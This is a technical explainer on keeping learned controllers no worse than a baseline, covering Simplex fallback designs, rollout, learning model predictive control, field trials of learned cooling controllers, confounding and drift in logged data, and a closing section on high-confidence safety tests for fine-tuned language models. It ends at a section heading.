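The input must stay between −1 and 1, and the deviation x must stay between −10 and 10. The baseline u = −0.5x takes x to 0.7x at each step, so it multiplies V(x) = x² by 0.49. While the baseline is running, the system therefore can't leave any region where V is at most c, provided that the baseline's input stays within its limits throughout the region. This requires |0.5x| ≤ 1, so the largest region this argument certifies is |x| ≤ 2. With several state variables, V is often a quadratic form xᵀPx and the region is an ellipsoid, as in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017).

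At each step, the decision module calculates the next state, 1.2x + u, for the proposed input u and accepts the input if that state is inside the region, between −2 and 2. Otherwise the baseline acts. At x = 1.5, the module accepts an input of 0.1, which leads to 1.9. It rejects 0.5, which would lead to 2.3, and the baseline's input of −0.75 takes the system to 1.05. If the system starts inside the region, it stays there, because accepted inputs keep the next state between −2 and 2 and the baseline's inputs reduce V.

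*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common rule that uses only the current state. The rule shrinks the region by the farthest the system could move in one step and switches to the old controller as soon as the state is outside the smaller region. In this example the system could move at most 1.4 in one step, so the high-performance controller could run only while |x| ≤ 0.6.

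Switching at the limit of 10 would be too late. At x = 6 the system is well within its limits, but even with the full input of −1 the state grows to 6.2, then 6.44, and passes 10 on the ninth step. A baseline that applies its full input whenever −0.5x would exceed the allowed range can keep any deviation up to 5 from growing. The Lyapunov argument certified only deviations up to 2, so the high-performance controller is kept out of states from which recovery was possible.

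Several designs try to let the high-performance controller operate in more states. According to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), computing the reachable states at run time gives that controller a much larger region than Lyapunov sets alone. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) keep several verified controllers for a mobile robot, construct safe regions for the current conditions as it drives, and switch to whichever controller recovers best. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) don't need a baseline verified beforehand, because their decision module does the necessary checks at run time. They prove that this is safe and apply it to neural networks that keep groups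 of F-16 aircraft from colliding.

These proofs are all about the system as modeled. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system behaves, and the original design may then stop working.

### Staying within limits at a higher cost

The Simplex guarantee does not cover performance. Suppose that each step in the example costs x² + u², and that the high-performance controller holds the deviation at 1.9 with a constant input of −0.38. The next state is always 1.9, so the decision module never intervenes. The baseline, starting from 1.9, would bring the deviation to zero at a total cost of 8.85. The high-performance controller costs 3.75 per step, so it exceeds that total after three steps.

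An operator who also wants a guarantee about cost has to add a performance test to the fallback.

### Handing control over and back

An old controller with a good record may still be unverified. Suppose the controller in the example has run for years, always starting from deviations below 1. Its log shows no failures, because the deviation only shrinks under its control. If a learned controller takes the deviation to 6 and then hands over, the old controller fails. The log contains no such state, so only a model or an experiment could have revealed the problem beforehand. The iced cooling coil presented the same problem, because the old controller had rarely run with one.

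In the original Simplex designs, a high-performance controller that proposed a bad action stayed disabled until a person turned it back on. If it were turned back on unchanged, it would probably make the same mistake again. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain a neural controller while the baseline is in charge. At every step they simulate what the neural controller would have done, penalize it if its action would have taken the system out of the recoverable region, and otherwise reward good performance.

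For their rover, the baseline takes over when the next step would bring an obstacle closer than the rover's stopping distance plus the margin, which comes to 0.41 meters at top speed. The neural controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 meters away, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. Over 10,000 runs from random starting points, the rover switched to the baseline in 456. The table shows how the neural controller then performed without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting points each time:

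| Retraining updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |

The final controller is clearly better. But after 20,000 updates the average return was lower than at the start, so this retraining doesn't guarantee that each version is at least as good as the last. The test also used the same obstacles as the training. Even after all the updates, the controller by itself proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, so it still needed the fallback.

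Their second example is an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. An overdose is hard to correct because the device can't remove insulin, so the baseline turns off the pump. A state is recoverable if blood glucose won't fall below 4 millimoles per liter with the pump off. A deliberately undertrained neural controller left the recoverable region in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards, and its average return nearly tripled. The recoverable region only protects against low blood sugar, and a patient whose pump stays off for long will eventually develop high blood sugar.

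A fallback can also interfere with learning, because a controller that never experiences the consequences of its mistakes may not learn to avoid them. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance an inverted pendulum in two ways. In one, the baseline replaced each unrecoverable action, and the learner trained on the replacement. In the other, the learner trained on its own bad action with a large penalty, and the run then ended safely. In 1,000 test runs without the fallback, the controllers trained on replacements took an unrecoverable action every time, while the penalized ones never did. The result was the same with both learning algorithms they tried.

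*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) compares two sources of samples for retraining while the baseline is in control. It favors the baseline's actions over simulated ones because they take fewer resources to obtain and don't require a model of the system.

### Improving on the baseline by rollout

A model can also support a guarantee about cost. The method is called rollout, and Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, treats it as a link between control engineering and reinforcement learning. Let g(x,u) be the cost of one step, which is never negative, f(x,u) the next state, and J(x) the total cost of following the baseline from state x onwards. Rollout chooses

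$$\tilde\mu(x)=\arg\min_u\big[g(x,u)+J(f(x,u))\big]$$

Rollout considers every possible action for the next step, assumes that the baseline takes over afterwards, and picks the action with the best predicted outcome. It repeats this at each new state, so in practice the baseline never takes over.

We can prove by induction that rollout never costs more than the baseline. Let Cₙ be the cost of using rollout for the first n steps and the baseline after that, so C₀ is the cost of the baseline alone. The plans behind Cₙ and Cₙ₊₁ reach the same state after n identical steps. The first plan then takes the baseline's action, the second takes the best action available, and both follow the baseline afterwards. The baseline's action is among the options, so Cₙ₊₁ is at most Cₙ, and therefore every Cₙ is at most C₀. The first n steps of rollout cost no more than Cₙ, because the remaining costs can't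 be negative, so the cost of rollout never exceeds C₀, however long it runs.

Rollout's action is never worse than the baseline's in any state, so rollout can replace the baseline all at once. With conservative policy iteration, by contrast, following the candidate policy could be justified only once in several hundred decisions.

### Working through the example

Set aside the limits on input and state, and keep the cost of x² + u² per step. Under the baseline, each step costs 1.25x² and multiplies x² by 0.49, so the total cost is 1.25/(1 − 0.49) = 2.45 times x². Rollout then minimizes

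$$x^2+u^2+2.45\,(1.2x+u)^2$$

which gives u = −0.852x. Using this input for one step and the baseline afterwards costs 2.02x². Using it for two steps costs 1.97x², and using it permanently costs 1.96x². The best possible controller costs 1.95x².

Repeating the procedure with the new controller as the baseline brings the cost even closer to the optimum. The gap shrinks from 0.50 for the original baseline to 0.012 after one round and about 0.00001 after two. Bertsekas attributes this speed to rollout being one round of policy iteration, which in problems like this is equivalent to Newton's method for solving equations. This also explains why a single round often brings most of the gain.

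The function J, which is 2.45x² here, also has the properties of a Lyapunov function. It shrinks at every step under both the old and new controllers. Bertsekas uses this property to show that rollout from a stable baseline, meaning one with a finite total cost from every state, gives a stable controller.

All this depends on the model. Suppose the input really has b times the effect that the model assumes, so that the next state is 1.2x + bu:

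| Actual strength b of the input | Cost of the baseline | Cost of the "improved" controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.50 | 2.71 |
| 1 (as modeled) | 2.45 | 1.96 |
| 1.4 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 2.32 |
| 2.6 | 1.26 | no limit |

If the input is twice as strong as modeled, the new controller's cost is nearly 80 percent higher than the old controller's. The new controller uses larger inputs, so it overshoots the target at each step. When the input is more than 2.58 times as strong as modeled, the overshoot grows with every step, while the old controller remains stable up to 4.4 times. If the input is weaker than modeled, the new controller's advantage grows. It loses that advantage only when the input is stronger than modeled, but a factor of about 1.35 is enough.

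### Conditions for the improvement

The baseline must be a fixed rule that gives one action for each state. Many practical baselines are instead planning heuristics, which produce a complete plan from the current state and may produce a different one at the next step. For example, a heuristic's original plan might have a total cost of 10, while its plan after a different first move has a total cost of 9. Rollout makes that move, but when the heuristic plans again, its plans for every possible next step could all have a total cost of 12. *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (2020) gives a condition that prevents this, called sequential improvement, and notes that without it rollout can cost more than the baseline.

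Calculating J can also take a lot of simulation. The amount grows exponentially with the number of steps that rollout looks ahead, and it also grows with the number of decisions made at once. For example, ten machines with five settings each can be set in about 9.8 million ways. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a version of rollout that chooses for one machine at a time. It needs only 50 evaluations in this example and still never performs worse than the baseline.

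*Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* (2021) shows that the guarantee still holds if J is known only on a set of states that the baseline never leaves once inside, and the lookahead ends in that set. This set plays the same role as the recoverable region in the Simplex architecture.

### Learning from one run to the next

Recorded runs can supply such a set. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) studies tasks that a system repeats from the same starting point, such as laps on a race track. Model predictive control plans a few steps ahead with a model, applies the first action, and then replans from the new state. The paper's version stores every state from every successful run, along with the lowest cost at which any of those runs finished from that state. Each plan must end in a stored state, and its total cost is the cost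 of the planned steps plus the stored cost of finishing from there.

The cost can't rise from one run to the next. At the start of a new run, the previous run's first few steps are a valid plan because they lead to a stored state, so the best plan costs no more than the whole previous run did. After each step, the rest of the current plan plus one more step along the stored run is still valid, so the next plan costs no more than what remained of the current one. The new run therefore costs no more than its first plan, and so no more than the previous run. Because of the stored run, there is also always a way to finish within the limits.

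In a test with two state variables and limits on both states and inputs, the first run had a cost of 57.20 and the second 49.93. After nine rounds of learning, the cost had settled at 49.92, matching the exact optimum. In another test, a simulated car had to drive around an obstacle in as few steps as possible. It took 39 steps in the first run and then 21, 18, 17 and 16.

The proof assumes an exact model, no disturbances, the same starting state for every run, and the existence of one successful run. The last assumption is often easy to meet. For example, a race car can complete a first lap by driving very slowly. Disturbances are harder to handle. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) extends the method to uncertain linear systems, but the falling costs it reports over four rounds are for the same system without the disturbances.

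### Fallbacks in real plants

Real installations often keep the existing controller as a fallback without either a recoverable region or an exact model. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a research factory's heating network with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and heat storage. A learned controller ran the plant, and the original rule-based controller took over whenever the buffer tank's temperature left its permitted range, which was 45 to 85 °C during production. The learned controller resumed once the temperature was back in range.

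| | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Real plant, 3 days: rules | Real plant, 3 days: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (kelvin) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

The simulator's total energy use was within about 6 percent of the measurements over two days, but the learned controller did better than the rules in simulation and worse in the real test. The real test was short and the two controllers began from different states, so the difference in cost could be due to chance, though the larger temperature shortfall is harder to explain that way. The fallback couldn't prevent these losses because it responded only to the tank's temperature limits.

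A cautious first step is to run the learned controller in shadow mode, where its recommendations are logged but not carried out. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, do this for 104 cooling units in hotels. Fixed rules limit how quickly a valve may move, and the software is set to return control to the existing system if the measured violation rate reaches 60 percent. But shadow mode can't show what the room temperatures would have been if the recommendations had been followed. Ali and colleagues conclude from a 60-day replay of recorded data that the controller is fit to take over, but that only a live pilot could establish whether it does better than the existing one.

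Google let a learned system control its data centers' cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that energy savings rose from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site's existing rules then took over. The savings are relative to performance before the system was installed, so other changes over the same period could account for part of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that the controller used it.

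*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) compared a learned controller for chillers with the existing rules at two sites, a university and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The learned controller and the rules ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The analysis compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

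By default the rules ran the plant, and an operator had to turn on AI control. The system went back to the rules if the learned controller exceeded a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The engineers could also turn off AI control. The controller had to meet 59 constraints on its actions, which the software could enforce exactly, and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as water temperatures. Luo and colleagues write that they couldn't guarantee the second group, because the outcome depends on predictions and the weather. In the experiment, the learned controller met those constraints most of the time, about as often as the rules did.

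The old controller's log was of little use for predicting what the new one would do. The old controller's rules were deterministic, so many settings hardly varied, and a model trained on the log often ignored the actions. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data from the learned controller, although they had about ten times as much from the old one. Importance weighting would have had the same problem, since it can't evaluate actions that the old policy never took.

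The live comparison still falls short of a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee. Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the savings. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, 2025) reports a smaller field test, in which a month of learned heating control in one house saved 20.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 38.3 percent. The chiller tests were longer, but they took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the controller did less well on hot days with high demand. It also retrained every day and received software fixes during the tests, so the savings came from a series of controllers rather than a single one.

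The analysis also left out the two hours after each change of controller, to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. If the learned controller had saved energy by leaving the building warmer, the analysis would have missed some of the energy the rules then used to cool it. During those hours the rules also had to recover from states that the learned controller had created, and the paper doesn't prove that they always could.

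## What the proof assumes, and remedies when it fails

The chiller trials compared two controllers in real buildings. A guarantee computed from a log relies on assumptions instead of such a comparison, and if an assumption is false, the new policy can be worse than the baseline even though the theorem is correct. In control engineering, the weak point is the model of the system. Guarantees from logged data assume that the reward covers everything that matters, that the baseline is itself acceptable, that the recorded facts explain the recorded actions, and that the future resembles the log. More data of the same kind does not make any of these assumptions true.

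### Losses hidden in a combined score

Suppose the cooling operator also wants to save electricity, and scores each policy by its success rate plus half the share of electricity it saves. A candidate saves 40 percent, which adds 0.20 to its score, but succeeds on only 48 percent of days, against the baseline's 61.6 percent. Its score is 0.064 higher than the baseline's, so it passes a safety test that allows no drop in the score. The theorem's guarantee holds for the score, but the candidate fails on about one more day in seven than the baseline does.

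Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, rule out this trade by setting a separate limit for each objective k:

$$\Pr\big(\rho_k(\pi)\ge\rho_k(\pi_b)-\zeta\ \text{ for every } k\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The user still picks weights for the objectives, but these only determine which of the permitted policies ranks best. Badly chosen weights can lead the user to miss a possible improvement, but they can't make a loss relative to the baseline acceptable.

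The multi-objective algorithm extends the soft version of baseline bootstrapping, which gives each state a budget ε for changing the policy. Within that budget, it maximizes the weighted return while keeping the estimated advantage over the baseline at or above zero for every objective. With a single objective, maximizing the return already satisfies this condition, because the baseline is always one of the options. With several objectives, the policy with the best weighted return may do worse than the baseline on one of them.

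The shortfall is provably at most εV_max/(1 − γ) on each objective. Adding objectives has little effect on the guarantee, because their number appears only inside a logarithm under a square root. But the proof relies on the soft variant's first theorem, so it inherits the faulty use of Hoeffding's inequality that Scholl and colleagues later corrected. The bound is also very loose. In the paper's test grid, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of 100 on an objective whose discounted total can't exceed 100.

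The tests used 100 random grids in which one objective rewarded reaching a goal quickly and the other penalized time spent in pits. A policy failed if it did worse than the baseline on either objective. Maximizing the weighted sum failed often at every log size. Adding the advantage conditions without the budget helped only on larger logs. The full method, with a small enough budget, stayed below the permitted failure rate of 10 percent at every log size. So did a version of the safety test that splits δ between the objectives.

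Satija and colleagues also used records from 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One objective was survival, and the other penalized treatments that doctors had given fewer than ten times in the same state. In 722 of the 750 states, the doctors' usual choice was to give no vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. A policy trained on survival alone recommended them in 562 of those states. With both objectives weighted equally, the constrained policy recommended them in 93.

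Deleting rare treatments from the data worked worse than penalizing them through a separate objective. When Satija and colleagues removed every treatment seen fewer than 100 times in a state, the survival-only policy's estimated score fell to 11, compared with 66 for the doctors. When they kept the data and penalized those treatments, the estimated score was 87.

All these scores are off-policy estimates. The survival-only policy's estimate with all the data was 97.7, on a scale where survival counts as 100 and death as −100. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that at least 98.8 percent of patients with sepsis survive.

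### Repairing an unsafe baseline

A limit set relative to the baseline still allows the baseline's own failures, so Galesloot and colleagues add an absolute limit, called a shield, which blocks actions that are too likely to end badly. The user has to specify the unsafe states, the target states, and which transitions are possible, while the transition probabilities come from the log.

The method starts by building an interval model, which gives each possible transition a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. If the log contains N examples of an action in a state, the range extends on either side of the estimate by

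$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

where δ_T is the total error allowance divided by the number of possible transitions. With 800 transitions and an allowance of 0.1, the margin is 0.22 for an action seen 100 times and 0.07 for one seen 1,000 times. With probability at least 0.9, all the true probabilities lie within their ranges.

The next step is to calculate the worst case by working backwards. Target states have the value 1 and unsafe states the value 0. An action's value is the lowest average value of its next states that the ranges allow, and a state's value is that of its best action. The result is a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. The shield allows only actions whose value is above 1 − θ, where the user picks θ.

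Suppose an action has an estimated 5 percent chance of leading into a trap and otherwise leads safely to the target. After 100 examples, the worst-case chance of the trap is 27 percent, so a shield with θ = 0.2 blocks the action, but after 1,000 examples it is 12 percent and the shield allows the action.

The shield also repairs the baseline by spreading the probability it gave to blocked actions equally over the allowed ones. For example, if the baseline chose three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield blocks the last, the repaired policy uses 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Baseline bootstrapping then runs as usual, copying the repaired policy where data are scarce.

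With high probability, every action the shield allows has a failure risk of at most θ in the true environment if the policy takes the safest actions afterwards. But the new policy doesn't have to take them, and the shield doesn't account for the risk from earlier actions. If a policy takes ten actions in a row that each carry a 10 percent risk, it fails about 65 percent of the time, although a shield with θ = 0.2 may allow each one. The improvement guarantee also doesn't ensure that the new policy does as well as the original baseline, because it compares the new policy with the repaired baseline, which may earn less.

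Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs for each experiment:

| Benchmark | States | Unsafe outcome | Permitted risk θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 50 | Entering a trap | 0.2 |
| River with a waterfall | 26 | Going over the edge | 0.2 |
| Frozen lake | 64 | Falling into a hole | 0.2 |
| Simplified Pacman | about 118,000 | Meeting a ghost | 0.01 |

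The shielded versions did better than the unshielded ones on small logs, but the difference mostly disappeared on large ones. On the frozen lake with little data, the shielded versions stayed out of the holes but didn't reach the goal. The gain was largest in Pacman, where the worst 1 percent of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every log size.

The comparison is biased toward the shield, because only the shielded methods knew which states were unsafe, and the baselines were partly random. The theorem probably explains little of the Pacman result, because bringing the margin down to 0.01 there takes about 80,000 examples of an action. When no action meets the threshold, the program allows the least risky action and any others nearly as safe, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

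### Decisions based on unrecorded facts

Importance weighting works only if the old policy's action probabilities depend on recorded facts alone. A controller that reads only logged sensors meets this condition. Doctors often don't, and neither do plant operators who override a controller because a pump sounds wrong.

Suppose half of all patients are frail, which doctors notice but don't write down. A drug lowers everyone's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, and doctors mostly give it to robust patients:

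| | Share given the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust patients | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Frail patients | 20% | 45% | 50% |

In the log, 77 percent of treated patients survive and 58 percent of untreated ones, because most of the treated patients were robust. Half of all patients got the drug, so each treated patient has a weight of 2, and the estimated survival rate for treating everyone is 77 percent. The survival rate under the doctors is 67.5 percent. With 10,000 test patients, the t-test's lower bound is about 75 percent, so the candidate passes easily. If the hospital then treats everyone, 65 percent survive, whereas 70 percent would have survived if it had treated nobody.

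With a larger log, the test would only give the wrong answer with higher confidence. Copying the baseline where data are thin doesn't help either, because both choices are common in the log.

This problem is known as confounding, and it has misled doctors about hormone therapy after menopause. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes an observational study that found 40 to 50 percent less coronary heart disease among women who took the hormones. A parallel randomized trial had to stop its hormone arm early because heart disease was more common in that group, and prescriptions then fell by 80 percent. One common explanation for the discrepancy is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise more and eat better.

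### Allowing for limited hidden influence

No calculation can detect such a hidden fact from the log alone, but we can ask how strong its influence would have to be to overturn the result. Kallus and Zhou assume that the true odds of a patient getting a treatment can differ from the odds calculated from the record by at most a factor of Γ (gamma). With Γ = 1 there is no hidden influence. In the example, the recorded odds are 1 to 1, and the true odds are 4 to 1 for robust patients and 1 to 4 for frail ones, so Γ is 4.

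Given Γ, the weight of a treated patient in the example is no longer exactly 2 but lies between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ. The lowest possible survival rate comes from giving the largest weights to patients who died, while keeping the average weight at 2. Ignoring sampling error, the ranges are:

| Γ | Lowest survival if everyone gets the drug | Survival if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0% | 58.0% |
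| 1.5 | 71.3% | 48.3% to 65.0% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 43.5% to 68.5% |
| 4 | 48.1% | 36.3% to 73.8% |
| True rate | 65% | 70% |

Kallus and Zhou's method picks the policy with the best worst-case gain over a baseline. If the baseline is to treat nobody, the method gives everyone the drug at Γ = 1.5 and keeps the baseline at Γ = 2. The guarantee holds only if the chosen Γ is large enough. Unlike sampling error, uncertainty about Γ doesn't shrink as the log grows.

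Kallus and Zhou prove that the true loss against the baseline is at most the calculated worst case plus an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of patients. The calculated worst case is never a loss, as in the method of Petrik and colleagues.

To choose Γ, they suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the treatment odds change. In the hormone data, apart from a few strong variables such as age, leaving one out changed the odds by about 20 percent or less. An analyst who believes that no unrecorded fact matters more than the weaker variables would guard against a Γ of up to about 1.2. This check would fail in the frailty example, where the unrecorded fact matters far more.

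They tested the method by learning policies from the observational data on 48,458 women and evaluating them on 13,594 women in the randomized trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an invented bonus for treatment. With a moderate bonus, methods that ignored hidden influence did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better than treating nobody for moderate values of Γ. With a very large bonus, the robust method did worse than the methods that ignored hidden influence because it treated too few women.

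### Better than which standard of care?

Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive the tightest possible bounds on a policy's performance for a given Γ. In the drug example with Γ = 4, the sharp lower bound on the survival rate from treating everyone is 48.1 percent, as in the table, while Kallus and Zhou's normalization of the weights gives 45.6 percent. The newer method also estimates its bounds with less variance.

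However, it chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome, which can differ from the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline. At Γ = 4, the worst-case outcome is 48.1 percent if everyone gets the drug and 36.3 percent if nobody does, so the method would give everyone the harmful drug even though it allows for the right amount of hidden influence.

A separate check compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, here 48.1 against 73.8 percent, and rejects the drug. Like similar checks, it would reject even the baseline if it were proposed as the new policy. Hess and colleagues write that a negative estimate of the worst-case loss guarantees an improvement, but their bound adds an error term to that estimate. For survival rates, with 10,000 patients, Γ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the error term is at least 0.95, while the largest possible loss is 1.

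In simulations with Γ = 2, ordinary methods did slightly better than both robust ones. From Γ = 4 upwards, the sharp method had the largest gain over a randomized policy. Hess and colleagues also used data from a randomized stroke trial. To create hidden influence, they dropped patients according to their blood pressure and then deleted the blood pressure column. Their method did best at Γ = 24, but they could identify that value only because they had the trial's true treatment probabilities.

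In both papers the baseline is a rule based on recorded facts, such as treating nobody, and doctors who use what they see at the bedside don't follow such a rule. Suppose half the patients are frail, and a drug raises their survival from 50 to 70 percent but lowers the others' from 90 to 70 percent. Doctors who give it only to frail patients achieve 80 percent survival. If the record doesn't show frailty, every rule based on it achieves 70 percent. A new rule could then be provably no worse than treating nobody and still be 10 points worse than the doctors. The record does include the doctors' survival rate, so an operator can compare the new rule with that as well.

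### When the environment drifts

Every guarantee computed from a log applies to the environment that produced the log. Suppose a building fills up with equipment over the 1,000 days of a log, so a candidate cooling policy's true success rate falls steadily from 76 to 56 percent while the baseline's stays at 61.6 percent. The candidate averages 66 percent, so with enough data it passes the test, even though it is already worse than the baseline on the day the operator installs it.

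For environments that change over time, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, instead require that, with high probability, the new policy perform at least as well as the existing one in a particular future episode. No algorithm can guarantee this without limits on the drift, and limits on how fast the environment changes don't help much on their own. If each transition distribution may change by a total of 0.001 per episode, with a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a policy's return can change by up to 9.9 per episode under their bound. After about 20 episodes, the return could be anywhere in its range of −100 to 100. They also give an example in which the bound is exact.

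They therefore assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time. Their algorithm uses importance weights to estimate how well a policy would have done in each past episode, fits a curve to the estimates, and extends it to the future episode. It gets confidence limits from the wild bootstrap, which resamples the errors around the curve. The candidate replaces the current policy only if the lower limit of its forecast is above the upper limit of the current policy's forecast.

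A forecast needs more data than an average. For a straight line fitted to evenly spaced days, the standard error at the end of the log is twice that of the average, so the same precision takes four times as many days. The method also assumes no sudden jumps, such as when a robot is damaged or gets new sensors. An operator can check how well the curve fits past data, but not whether the trend will continue.

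Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, use such forecasts to search for a good future policy, without a safety guarantee. They observe that minimizing performance on some of the old data can help. A straight-line forecast, for example, gives negative weight to the first third of the log, so a policy that would have done badly in that period looks more promising because its trend rises more steeply. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead forecasts the environment itself and optimizes a policy within the forecast. This requires an observable quantity that fully determines the drift, such as the amount of equipment in the building.

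### Policies that change the people they serve

Both papers by Chandak and colleagues forecast from past trends, and the one with the guarantee assumes that the policy's own actions don't cause the drift. Suppose a new antibiotic cures 90 percent of patients and the old one 80 percent, but bacteria become resistant to the new one, so each month of giving it to everybody lowers its cure rate by 2 points. After five months it is no better than the old one, and after a year it cures 66 percent. If doctors previously gave it to one patient in twenty, the log shows almost no decline, so a forecast from that log would be about 90 percent.

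A pilot in a single ward would miss most of the decline too, because resistance depends on use across the whole hospital. Kallus and Zhou assume that one patient's outcome doesn't depend on other patients' treatment, and that assumption fails here.

In principle, an analyst can include the level of resistance in the state, so that a policy that raises resistance receives lower rewards later. But the data from the whole hospital then form only one run of this larger process, and under the old policy that run never reached the states that matter.

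### Watching the new policy and going back

Some failures therefore appear only after release, and the operator needs a rule for returning to the baseline. The procedure of Chandak and colleagues repeats its test as new data arrive, but once a candidate passes, later candidates have to beat it. The original baseline, despite its longer record, could return only as a new candidate with strong evidence in its favor.

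An operator can reverse this by running the old cooling controller on one randomly chosen day of every two and the new one on the other, and using the betting test with the stakes on the old controller. If the new controller's success rate has dropped to 50 percent, against 61.6 percent for the old one, the wealth with the best stake takes about 440 days to grow from 1 to 20, the threshold 1/δ for δ = 0.05.

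Returning to the baseline doesn't require such strong evidence, because a needless return loses only the improvement, a few percentage points of success in this example. If the operator accepts a 50 percent chance of ever making that mistake, the wealth needs to reach only 2, which takes about 100 days.

The test also has to restart at regular intervals. While the new controller is doing better, the bets lose money, and with little money left the test would take much longer to detect a later decline. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

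Running the old controller on half the days gives up half of the improvement, and running it on fewer days would make it slower to detect that the new controller has become worse. But running the old controller also shows whether the baseline still works. A change in the building that made the new controller worse may have made the old one worse too, and data from before the change can't show whether it did.

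## Applying the test to language models

A language model is easier to test than a cooling controller. For a single question and answer, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the run ends after one step. An operator can give recorded prompts to a new model without showing users the answers, so the test can score the new model's own responses without importance weights. Those weights would vary too much to be useful here, even though the operator knows both models' output probabilities exactly. A model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight of a 200-token response is a product of 200 probability ratios.

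The reward is the hardest part to measure because nobody records how helpful or harmful each response was. A second model, trained on human judgments, has to score the responses instead.

### A safety test after training

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the Seldonian accept-or-reject procedure to this setting. Their data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one label for the more helpful response and another for the more harmful one. The first label trains a reward model r and the second a cost model C. Both models assume that the probability of people preferring response y⁺ to y⁻ depends only on the difference in score:

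$$\Pr(y^+\succ y^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)]}}$$

A difference of 2, for example, means that people prefer the first response 88 percent of the time.

Training then raises the average reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model (the model as it was before this stage), while keeping the cost under a limit τ. The limit is deliberately pessimistic:

$$\text{mean}(C)+K\cdot\text{sd}(C)\le\tau,\qquad K=\frac{4t}{\sqrt B}+\frac{2t}{\sqrt n}$$

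B is the number of responses in a training step, n is the number of prompts in the later safety test, and t is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1. With 128 responses per step and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5, so training targets an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit. Passing the safety test requires an average only 0.02 standard deviations below it.

In the test, the trained model answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. The algorithm returns the model if the bound is at most τ and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero, which is correct only when τ = 0. As in the earlier safety test, a model whose average cost exceeds τ passes with probability at most δ.

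The theorem assumes, as the t-test usually does, that the average is normally distributed. This is nearly true for 4,000 prompts unless a few responses have enormous costs. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need this assumption, but if costs could lie anywhere between −20 and 20, its margin would be 0.68, compared with 0.04 for the t-test when the standard deviation is 2. The guarantee also covers only prompts from the same source as the test prompts, as Chittepu and colleagues point out.

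### Thirty trials and five limits

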